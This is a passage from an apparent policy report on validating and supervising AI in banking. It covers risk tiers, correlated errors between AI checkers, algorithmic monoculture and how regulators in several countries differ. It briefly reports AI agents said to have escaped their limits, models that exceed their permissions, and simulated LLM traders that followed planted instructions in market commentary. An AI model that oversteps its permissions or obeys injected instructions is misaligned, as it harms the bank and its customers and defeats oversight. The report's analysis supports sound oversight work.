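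There is some evidence that validators' workloads are growing, but most of it is weak. McKinsey reports that validations rose by more than 10% in a year and that about 80% of the banks it surveyed expected more models to need validation in the next year. Only 4% had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI, and 25% had dedicated teams. Most of the survey's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 banks, in which 4% would be one bank. McKinsey also sells advice on this subject.

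In the *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* from Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, 36% of 230 banking professionals named model governance and validation as the main barrier to scaling AI safely. The four listed answers add up to 100%, and none is cost or a shortage of skilled staff, so the survey can't show whether governance and validation are a bigger obstacle than those.

Neither survey reports how many validations are overdue, which would be better evidence of a backlog. But a backlog can build up quickly. If the 18-person team's workload grew by 10% and the bank hired nobody, the team would fall about 400 person-days behind in the first year, equivalent to 26 full validations.

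### How risk tiers go wrong

The plan with 18 people works only if the 120 systems that get full validation are the riskiest. According to McKinsey, banks traditionally set tiers by financial impact, importance to regulators and the complexity of the method. It suggests adding factors such as how freely a system can act, how sensitive its data are and whether it could treat people unfairly.

A simple way to combine such factors is to score each from one to five and add up the scores. Suppose the top tier starts at 15 points. The refund agent described earlier might score one for the amount at stake in each decision, three for complexity, three for the number of customers affected, two for data sensitivity and five for freedom to act. That makes 14, so it gets a two-day check, although it pays out €27,000 on a normal day without anyone approving individual refunds. Adding the scores lets four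 modest ones offset an extreme one. The bank could avoid this by putting any system that scores five on any factor in the top tier.

The system's owner usually knows it best but has a reason to score its risk low, because a two-day check delays a launch much less than a 15-day validation. So someone in the second line should confirm the score. The score can also go out of date. A tool that drafts replies for staff becomes riskier when the bank lets it send them, which is why the FSB wants firms to reassess risk throughout a system's life. If the bank gives a language model one tier for all its uses, a tier that suits the meeting notes may be far too low for the complaints, so McKinsey recommends a tier for each use.

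Tiering saves less staff time than it first seems to, because systems feed one another. The payslip reader feeds a credit model in the top tier, so it arguably belongs there too, however harmless it looks. If each of the 120 top-tier systems has two such feeders, and none are shared, the top tier grows to 360 systems. The bank then needs 32 people instead of 18, not counting reviews of changes. For some feeders, it might reasonably check only the connection, but it first has to know that the connection exists.

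The bank can measure how often it puts systems in the wrong tier. Suppose an independent reviewer spends half a day on each of 200 randomly chosen systems in the lower tier and finds that ten belong in the top tier. About 54 of the 1,080 systems in the lower tier are then probably misplaced, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 100. The review takes 100 working days, less than half of one person's year, and the bank learns much more from it than from a count of completed validations.

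### Using AI to validate and monitor AI

AI could help a small validation team do more work. McKinsey claims in an article that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50% and that AI agents could save even more, but it doesn't explain there how the savings were measured.

Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that comparisons with manual work overstate the benefit of AI agents, because some of the time saved comes from organizing records and running ordinary automated tests, which a bank could do without an agent. A fair trial would compare those tests alone with the same tests plus an agent. To illustrate this, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote simple programs to stand in for agents and ran them on six versions of the scorecard containing five faults. One program only repeated the automated tests' results. It scored three out of five on the usual measure but found neither of the two faults the tests had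 missed. The study has not yet evaluated a real agent.

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (2025) used real agents to check a model's documentation, replicate its results and assess whether the model was sound. The researchers carefully verified each output themselves, so the work shows that agents can attempt these tasks, but not how much time they would save a bank.

Large banks could benefit from such agents more easily than small ones. In an example from Ahmadi Achachlouei, an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the agent must save 67 hours per validation at a bank with ten validations and 14 hours at a bank with 50. By the same formula, it must save only about six hours at a bank with 120. If a full validation takes 15 seven-hour days, the agent must save 6% of the work at the bank with 120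 validations and 64% at the bank with ten. Any hours staff spend correcting the agent must be subtracted from the hours it saves.

The more serious problem is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one data set, with 71 models and four possible answers to each question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced agreement 33% of the time. Suppose an assistant gets 100 such questions wrong, and a checker that answers the same questions gets 40 of them wrong too. The checker would accept about 13 of the assistant's errors if their wrong answers matched only at random, but 24 at the 60% rate.

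Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, so a bank shouldn't choose a worse checker just to avoid shared errors, but the mistakes that remain are harder for another good model to catch. Models acting as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

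*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together. These figures probably overstate the problem, because forecasters can make the same errors without reasoning badly. For example, if two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss.

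Buying the checker from a different company is therefore a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that the checker will avoid the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) says that an audit should measure how the models behave and compare that with relevant failures. A bank can test an AI checker with planted errors, as it would a human reviewer. It can also leave calculations to ordinary software, which won't share the language model's mistakes. Ahmadi Achachlouei recommends adding a fixed test whenever an AI checker finds a new kind of error that such a test could catch, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the AI to find it again.

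People still have to check that the tests work. An earlier version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's software passed all 41 of its checks even though its comparison tool never ran the program it was supposed to compare. At a bank with 1,200 systems, a similar fault in a shared monitoring tool could make every dashboard show no problems, whether or not there were any.

### When many banks rely on one model

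A bank can validate all its systems properly and still be part of a wider failure. Suppose ten banks use AI for the same task and each bank's AI has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The table compares banks whose failures are independent with banks that share one model and all fail when it does.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
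| Chance that at least one bank's AI fails | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.09% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% |

Each bank's validators would measure the same 2% risk in both cases, so none of them would see the difference. With the shared model, more years pass without a failure, but when the model does fail, customers can't turn to another bank. In practice, the chance of a failure at every bank at once would be a bit below 2%, because banks add their own data, limits and fallbacks.

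Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave everyone worse off overall.

Monoculture could also shut some people out of credit. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can normally try another, but that won't help if every bank's model makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. The 20% includes some people who were unsuitable. They also cite earlier work arguing that monoculture can help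 applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice.

In financial markets, the worry is that AI traders will all buy or sell at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the part of each model's trading that corrects a wrong price from the rest. If the rest has variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between models, the variance of the average across *N* models is

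(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Averaging across more models reduces the variance that is independent between them, but not the variance they share. In tests of seven language models, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and adding models could not bring the variance of the average below about 0.010. Ten independent models would have brought it down to 0.002. More capable models were more strongly correlated, while having the same supplier made no significant difference. These patterns may not hold for other models, because seven models give only 21 pairs, and those pairs overlap.

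Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market. With good information, the models moved prices closer to the asset's true value, and adding more models moved prices closer still. In another version, every trader read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow bad instructions, and real traders would also see conflicting views.

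Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated bank runs. Fifteen AI depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank that would survive if they stayed. Nobody told them to cause trouble, but the bank failed in 77% of the runs. Letting depositors form coalitions and commit to staying reduced the failure rate to 26%. Fu and colleagues deliberately set up the bank so that it could survive or fail, and all the depositors in a run used the same model. The study had no human comparison group, so the 77% doesn't show that AI depositors panic more than people do.

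There is good evidence that language models share errors, but only simulations suggest that this could destabilise markets. The FSB lists market correlations among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. It also says there is little evidence so far of generative AI trading fully autonomously. That limits the immediate danger but leaves little real trading to study.

To judge how close banks are to the right-hand column of the table, authorities would need to know which banks use which models for which decisions. The FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) suggests indicators for tracking this kind of dependence and discusses how authorities can fill gaps in their data.

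## What do supervisors in different countries require?

Supervisors' requirements differ from country to country, and most apply to each bank separately, although authorities may also worry about many banks sharing one model. To compare the requirements, suppose a bank wants a language-model agent to help decide loans to small businesses. When a bakery applies for a loan of 50,000 in the local currency, the agent reads its accounts, requests anything missing, runs the bank's existing credit model and writes a recommendation. A loan officer then decides.

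In all the places compared here, general banking law requires the bank to manage its risks, whatever technology it uses. The table lists the main additional texts that apply to this agent.

| | Main text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US (national banks) | OCC guide for its examiners, November 2026 | None for banks |
| Euro area | ECB expectations about governance | Not law, but based on binding governance rules |
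| EU | AI Act, if the agent assesses a person's creditworthiness | Binding, with the main duties due in December 2027 |
| UK | PRA model risk principles, in effect since May 2024 | Expectations, backed by binding rules |
| Singapore | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Not law, but the supervisor would weigh compliance |
| Hong Kong | Principles from 2019 and guidance on generative AI from 2024 | Not law, but the supervisor expects banks to follow them |

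### The US model guidance and the gap for agents

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how many things could go wrong together, and too few people had independently challenged those models.

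SR 11-7 therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the skill to find a model's faults, some independence from its developers, and enough influence to get the faults fixed. Validators were to examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. The €10,000-loan model went through this routine at the start. SR 11-7 defined a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a system that estimates a default probability much better than one that writes a recommendation about a bakery.

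On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance. The agencies excluded generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring at the same time.

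In the test case, the new guidance covers the credit model but not the agent that runs it. If the agent copies the bakery's revenue into the wrong field, the credit model will calculate the bakery's default risk from incorrect data. Validators could follow every principle in SR 26-2 and still approve the credit model, because the model itself works correctly.

The agencies also made the guidance explicitly unenforceable, so a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. SR 11-7 wasn't law either, although American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines a rule broadly, and the main consequence is that an agency has to send the document to Congress, which can vote to overturn it. American Banker therefore reads too much into the conclusion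 when it treats it as proof that SR 11-7 carried the full weight of a supervisory expectation.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". They seem not to have issued it by early December. The request would only be a first step, because agencies use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to write rules or guidance.

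### What OCC examiners may now ask

The OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap on 4 November by issuing a guide for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" has been the US administration's official name for AI since an executive order this autumn, so the title refers to AI of any kind, including ordinary banking software. The OCC disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the guide and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

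The guide has sixteen components grouped under six "pillars", and two components appear under two pillars each. The last column below applies them to the lending agent, using the summary in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which records can it open, and may it ever approve a loan? |
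| Risk | Risk classification | What happens to the bank and the bakery if a recommendation is wrong? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Can the officer really disagree? Who can read the prompts and logs? |
| Oversight | Governance; human review; performance monitoring; reporting | Who owns the agent, and would monitoring reveal rare but serious errors? |
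| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Has the bank practised suspending it and carrying on without it? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; suppliers; internal audit | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

Examiners decide how closely to look at a bank's use of AI based on what could go wrong. The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed to the AI, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

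The guide gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists factors that a bank might weigh when classifying a use, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, what the system is allowed to do and which other systems depend on it. The lending agent should have stricter controls if the bank lets it approve loans below $20,000 by itself, even if the language model stays the same. Like the FSB, the OCC suggests reassessing a use when it changes materially.

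The November guide sorts AI better than the April guidance, which starts with the technology. Under SR 26-2, a fixed-rule program that automatically pays out loans does not count as a model, however much money it moves. The November guide at least gives examiners a reason to look at such a program.

The OCC's guide for examiners sets no requirements for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks must still operate safely, soundly and lawfully, a general duty the OCC repeated when it released the guide, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

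If the lending agent fails, an examiner can't object merely because the bank skipped one of the sixteen components. Under the OCC's regulations, criticism should be specific about practices or conditions that could harm the bank's soundness, hurt consumers or break the law. Saying that the bank has no testing plan would probably not be specific enough, but an examiner could say that the bank has lent $30 million on the agent's advice without checking whether the agent can read the accounts of seasonal businesses, because that describes a danger to the bank. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit also applies, because Regulation B covers business applicants, though its procedures for them are somewhat different.

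Banks will probably prepare for the questions anyway. Morrison Foerster advises that the guide shows what examiners may consider, and a compliance officer who has read the sixteen components is unlikely to ignore them before an inspection. The guide could therefore work much like a requirement, even though the OCC did not consult on it as one.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies are the main supervisors of about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC's guide therefore covers only about a fifth of US banks, though that fifth includes the largest.

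### What the ECB expects

The ECB has no separate rulebook for AI either. Machado described its approach as technology-neutral, saying that the ECB supervises how banks use a technology and how that affects their risks. But Machado's speech was more direct than the OCC's guide about what a bank should do before launch.

If the bank considers the lending agent a material use of AI, the second line would have to assess its risks before it handles a real loan application. Someone would need to be clearly accountable for decisions that rely on the agent. The bank's risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk the board will accept, should reflect the risks from AI. The OCC says banks needn't define a separate risk appetite for AI, and a euro-area bank may not need one either if its existing statement covers the agent properly.

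Machado also expects banks to show where AI creates value and what it costs. Machado accepts ambitious plans but sees an unclear strategy or cost-benefit analysis as a warning sign. Some banks would struggle to meet this expectation, since banks in the ECB's workshops had trouble quantifying the benefits of much simpler models.

The ECB cares about the data behind the agent because bias in it can endanger the bank as well as treat borrowers unfairly. Suppose the bank's past loans to restaurants went mostly to long-established owners, who rarely defaulted. An agent that relies on those records might recommend generous terms for restaurants in general, including new ones. According to Machado, the danger to the bank arises if such a bias leads it to underestimate risk or lend too much to one kind of borrower.

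A speech creates no legal duties, but EU banking law requires sound governance, and the European Banking Authority's guidelines set out the board's final responsibility and the need for independent challenge. If the bank launched the agent without a second-line assessment, the ECB could treat that as a governance failure even without a rule about AI. The ECB also plans a more targeted look at generative AI in 2026–28, which Machado said could lead to further supervisory action.

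### When the AI Act applies to a business loan

The AI Act is the only law in the table that sets detailed, binding duties for credit AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings. It therefore covers the bakery if the baker trades under her own name, but not if the borrower is a limited company. Even then, the Act probably applies if the company's owner has to guarantee the loan personally and the agent assesses her finances too.

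The Act still covers the agent even if an officer makes the final decision. It exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. An agent that checks whether every page of the accounts has arrived might qualify, but one that judges whether the baker is likely to repay almost certainly wouldn't.

The duties depend on the bank's role. A bank that builds the agent counts as the "provider", even if it rents the language model. Before launch, it must set up a process for managing risks, check that its data is suitable, write technical documentation, and design the agent so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. It must also test accuracy and security, then declare that the agent meets the requirements. For credit assessment, the bank itself checks whether the agent meets them.

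Under the EU AI Act, a bank that buys a finished lending agent is a "deployer" and has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep the logs under the bank's control for at least six months, and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. But the bank can become the provider, with the heavier duties, if it turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for assessing borrowers, which a lending department could do just by writing new instructions for a chatbot. The Act reduces duplicate work by letting banks meet some of the duties through the governance that banking law already requires.

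The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. For a bank with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €60 million. Neither the duties nor the fines apply to the lending agent yet, because the EU postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act generally doesn't cover a high-risk system that was already in use before the duties began unless its design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives a bank an incentive to launch the agent in November 2027, before the new duties apply, and then put off improvements that might bring it into scope. The bank probably couldn't do so for long with a rented language model, since the developer will eventually withdraw the version it uses, and adapting to a new one may require a significant change to the agent's design.

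### The UK's principles, and Parliament's complaint

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published five model risk principles for banks in 2023. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so they don't cover many small banks.

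The PRA's definition of a model fits the lending agent better than the American definition does. It allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a written recommendation can count as an output. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of the PRA's principles to complex rule-based software that materially affects decisions. A UK bank covered by the principles would therefore enter the agent in its model inventory, give it a tier and have independent staff validate it. An executive is responsible for the whole framework. The principles are expectations, so the PRA can't fine a bank just for departing from them, but it can act if the same conduct breaks its binding rules on risk management.

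In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for practical FCA guidance by the end of the year.

Breeden rejected the description in April, citing the 2023 principles, surveys, an AI forum with industry, and roundtables with firms. At two roundtables in October, the PRA gave chief risk officers its thoughts on applying the principles to AI, including model tiers, explainability, validation and monitoring. Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable but didn't promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was studying scenarios for its wider stress testing and working with foreign authorities to simulate AI agents that trade in the same direction.

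The Bank had plainly been studying AI for years, but most of the activities in the letter help the authorities learn about banks or banks learn from each other. Few change what a bank must do before it launches a lending agent. The letter's defence was that advanced AI did not yet present a systemic risk, though the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought the risks could grow quickly.

The position has changed since then, with Breeden's June speech on agents and the FCA's October examples of good practice. But the examples add no requirements, so the Committee may reasonably feel that it has received guidance that does not settle what is enough.

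### Singapore and Hong Kong

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Besides older models, they cover generative AI and agents, which US agencies later left out of theirs.

Under the proposal, a bank would first identify where it uses AI and record each use in an inventory. It would then judge how much each use matters, based on its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and apply controls in proportion. These controls would cover data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, suppliers, testing and changes. The board and senior managers would oversee this work. Firms would get a 12-month transition after the final guidelines come out.

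The idea of reliance is useful for assessing the lending agent. The officer formally decides every application, but if officers rarely depart from the agent's recommendation, the bank relies on the agent far more than its process chart suggests. Guidelines in Singapore aren't legally binding, and a bank can't be fined simply for ignoring them, but the authority can consider whether a bank follows them when it assesses how risky the bank is.

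The Hong Kong Monetary Authority published general principles for banks' use of AI in 2019 and guidance on consumer protection and generative AI in 2024. In the 2024 guidance, it expects banks to keep a person in control of decisions in the early stages of customer-facing uses. Banks should also consider letting customers opt out of generative AI or ask for human intervention, where practicable. The lending agent should satisfy the expectation of human control, at least formally, because the officer decides on the bakery's loan.

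Hong Kong also runs a sandbox, a supervised setting where banks can try generative AI and get feedback from the authority before releasing it more widely. A bank unsure how to test the lending agent could apply to try it there. Taking part is voluntary, and a successful trial doesn't guarantee that the agent will do well with later borrowers.

### Principles against rules

Supporters of flexible principles argue mainly that AI changes faster than rules can. SR 11-7 supports their argument, because its idea of independent challenge still makes sense for an agent but its definition of a model is outdated. A detailed rule can also require the wrong thing. In the experiment with US loan specialists, people who saw the AI's estimate did worse than the AI alone, so a common-sense rule that an officer must review every AI lending decision could have locked in worse decisions.

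Some commentators think existing powers are enough. Patrick Harker (2026), who formerly led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must deal with the risks even where regulators find definitive guidance impractical.

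Banks' trade groups want both flexibility and clear rules. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation. In August, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the association had urged Congress to set baseline standards and avoid a patchwork of state laws, provided the standards didn't duplicate or contradict banks' existing duties. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* calls existing principles on models and suppliers the right starting point, but says they should be adapted to models that change continuously and act by themselves. It argues that clear rules have often helped financial innovation and that ambiguity prevents it.

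In June, the US senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote to the Treasury secretary that unclear regulation of agents holds back innovation and puts banks and their customers at risk. Christian Lau of the AI company Dynamo AI told a congressional hearing that many bank projects never go live because banks can't answer questions about managing the risk, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking's AI Promise and Pitfalls*. Lau's company supplies AI, so it has an interest in removing such obstacles, but the complaint is plausible.

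Unclear requirements probably delay small banks more than large ones. Suppose the lending agent would save a large bank $100,000 a month, and regulators will take a year to publish a rule. Waiting would cost the bank $1.2 million in lost savings. If it launches now, there is a 30% chance that it will have to rebuild the agent for $1 million to comply with the rule. That is an expected cost of $300,000, so the bank should launch now. A small bank that would save $10,000 a month would lose only $120,000 by waiting, so it should wait if it faces the same chance and cost of rebuilding. These calculations leave out any harm to borrowers, which neither bank would necessarily pay for.

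A shared answer can also be cheaper. If 100 banks each spend $50,000 on legal advice about the same question, they spend $5 million in total, and many will still get different answers. One clear rule could save most of that money, but if the rule is wrong, all 100 banks will follow it.

American Banker notes that AI suppliers often limit their contractual liability to 12 months of fees, and that since January US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank may therefore bear most of the cost of an AI failure without knowing in advance which precautions a court or supervisor will consider reasonable.

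Consumer advocates worry less about delay than about banks facing too few consequences. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) warned Congress that giving companies immunity from the rules would encourage risky conduct and leave the people it hurts to bear the harm. It also wants meaningful safeguards against "black box" decisions that look objective but may not have been shown to be reliable. The lack of consequences is a weakness of unenforceable guidance, because a bank that cuts corners may save money for years before an examiner can point to any damage.

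In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for much firmer AI laws. They warned of a potential threat to the financial system after AI agents from OpenAI and other developers escaped their limits (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). They want federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with public findings, and continued powers for the states. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this with the federal banking agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance all year.

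The attorneys general were writing about AI developers, though. Federal tests might usefully show a bank that a language model tends to exceed its permissions, but they wouldn't show whether the bank's agent can tell a bakery's revenue from its profit. Letting states keep their powers would also preserve the patchwork of rules that the American Bankers Association wants to avoid.

Specific rules don't always bring certainty either. The AI Act's deadline for credit systems was postponed by 16 months, so a bank that prepared for the original date paid for compliance earlier than it had to. The Act also treats the same agent differently depending on whether the baker has formed a company, although the agent could misread the accounts in the same way in both cases.

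Some requirements seem safe to make binding because they don't depend on the technology. A bank should be able to name the person responsible for an agent, show that it tested the agent before launch and report serious failures. How many tests to run, or when an officer should review a recommendation, depends much more on how the agent is used. A supervisor could still specify the result it wants. For example, it could ask for evidence that the agent misstates a business's income in fewer than one case in 1,000, and let the bank choose how to produce that evidence.

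### No good evidence yet on which approach works better

No available data show that either principles or rules lead to safer or faster adoption. The share of large euro-area banks that use AI is slightly higher than the share of firms in the UK survey, but this isn't evidence that the EU's stricter law speeds adoption, because the UK survey covers many other kinds of firm and the AI Act's main duties for credit have not started. The UK's principles didn't stop firms from adopting generative AI, since adoption has grown rapidly there since 2024, but the technology also improved a lot over those two years, so the growth isn't evidence that the principles helped.

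Firms give mixed accounts of what delays AI adoption. When the UK authorities asked in 2022 how their rules applied to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, according to Breeden's letter. At the Bank's roundtables in late 2025, firms described delays that came partly from their own second-line staff, so a new rule might not shorten them.

The AI Act could provide a fairer test. From December 2027, a bank might use the same agent for sole traders, whom the Act covers, and small companies, which it mostly doesn't. Researchers could compare how launch time, cost and error rate change for each group. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because a bank might apply the stricter controls to both groups for simplicity.

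Safety will be harder to measure than speed, because serious failures should be rare. Suppose one bank in 50 has a serious AI lending failure each year under principles, and one in 100 does under rules. With 100 banks in each group, that would be about two failures a year under principles and one under rules. Researchers would need about 68 failures across both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which would take about 23 years. If banks also reported smaller incidents and near misses, a little over two years of reports would be enough, provided these were ten times as common and occurred in the same two-to-one ratio. Authorities in different countries would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

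## Can supervisors see, test and correct what banks run?

To oversee a bank's AI, a supervisor must be able to obtain information about the systems the bank runs, test them without relying on the bank's own results, judge whether the findings are acceptable, and compel the bank to make changes.

A supervisor may be able to see, test or correct a bank's AI without being able to do all three. Suppose a bank reports that its chat assistant gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 conversations. A supervisor that can't test the assistant has to rely on the bank's figure. If it can test and finds one error in 200 conversations, someone still has to judge whether that is too many, given that staff may do no better. And if the supervisor decides that it is too many but can only offer advice, the bank can keep using the assistant unchanged.

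Supervisors have strong formal powers to obtain information and compel change. They can demand internal documents, carry out on-site inspections, restrict a bank's business or require it to hold more capital. The ECB can also charge a bank for each day that it fails to comply with a decision. In November 2025 it charged the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 because the bank had failed for 65 days to comply with a decision about assessing climate risks. The ECB could do the same over AI, although a charge of about €2,900 a day wouldn't worry a large bank. Supervisors often don't need to use their formal powers. Schroeder (2026) points out in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely even with guidance that isn't binding.

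Testing and judging depend more on whether the supervisor has people who understand the system.

### Examining one refund agent

Suppose an examiner has three weeks to review the version of the refund agent that the bank bought from a software vendor. The agent can refund up to €200 on a dispute without approval.

She starts with documents: the inventory entry and risk tier, the validation report, the vendor's contract, the list of tools the agent can use, and the records of changes, incidents and complaints. These mostly show what the bank meant to do, but they can reveal gaps quickly. If validators approved the agent in March and the vendor switched language models in June, she will want to see the tests of the new model.

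Next, she should check the logs against refunds she picks herself from the payment system, because a refund that never reached the agent's logs can't turn up in a sample drawn from them. If she picks 300 refunds and finds a complete log entry for every one, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of refunds lack a complete entry.

She can test the agent's limits without knowing anything about language models. She has staff use the agent's login in a test copy of the system to attempt a refund of €201, a second refund for the same dispute, a refund to a different card, and a series of refunds totalling more than €40,000 in a day. The software should block all of them. Then she asks the manager on duty to suspend the agent, times how long it takes, and checks that waiting refunds remain on hold and that staff can take over unfinished cases. This might take two days and would teach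 her far more than reading the bank's policy on kill switches.

Checking the agent's decisions takes longer. She picks 300 small claims and has two experienced people from outside the disputes team each decide all of them without seeing the agent's answers. At 15 minutes a claim, that takes about 11 working days each. If the agent got 15 wrong, its error rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

Suppose most of the 15 are wrongful refusals of customers who wrote in poor English. The examiner wants to know why, but the vendor keeps the agent's instructions secret and doesn't itself know what the developer trained the model on. Unless the bank's contract or the law gives her access to those companies, she can't trace the cause any further. She can still establish the harm by having someone rewrite the same claims in fluent English without changing the facts, running both versions several times and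 comparing the answers. So a supplier's secrecy hinders explanation more than testing, as long as the supplier lets the bank run the extra cases.

An examiner's lack of skill can do more damage, because it may go unnoticed. A bank might show her 3,000 passed tests, but if most are rewordings of the same few hundred questions, they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests. An examiner who doesn't ask where the questions came from will accept the result, and her report will look complete.

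Even a good examination covers just one system. Retesting five systems at each of the ECB's 110 banks, at 15 working days per system, would take about 38 people a full year. If validators had wrongly passed 5% of each bank's systems, five retests at one bank would have only a 23% chance of including any of them, but the 550 retests across all the banks would include about 28. The ECB would therefore learn a good deal about how far it can trust banks' validation in general, but rather little about most individual banks.

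### What the ECB has asked for

The ECB mostly learns about banks' AI from the banks. It counts how many banks use AI for credit scoring from what they report, and banks assess their own controls in its annual IT Risk Questionnaire. The ECB also runs targeted reviews of one subject across several banks, and on-site inspections, in which a team works inside one bank and can examine its systems directly.

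In July, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to banks' chief executives about attackers who use AI. The recipients included Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Buch asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The immediate priorities were to fix software flaws faster, detect attacks better and check whether the bank's controls on suppliers were good enough. Supervisory teams will discuss each plan with the bank and follow the bank's progress, and the ECB will compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

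These plans deal mainly with other people's AI. A bank could submit an excellent one without knowing how often its own chat assistant is wrong. Each plan is also only a commitment to act, so to find out whether repairs have become faster, the ECB would have to measure something like the number of days serious flaws stay open.

The exercise has also displaced other supervisory work. Buch moved the deadline for the IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up banks' IT staff. The ECB may also adjust inspections and the follow-up to earlier recommendations in areas outside the cyber priorities, if they would take up a lot of the same specialists' time. That is sensible if attacks sped up by AI are the more urgent problem, but it could give a bank extra time to fix credit model controls that inspectors had told it to fix.

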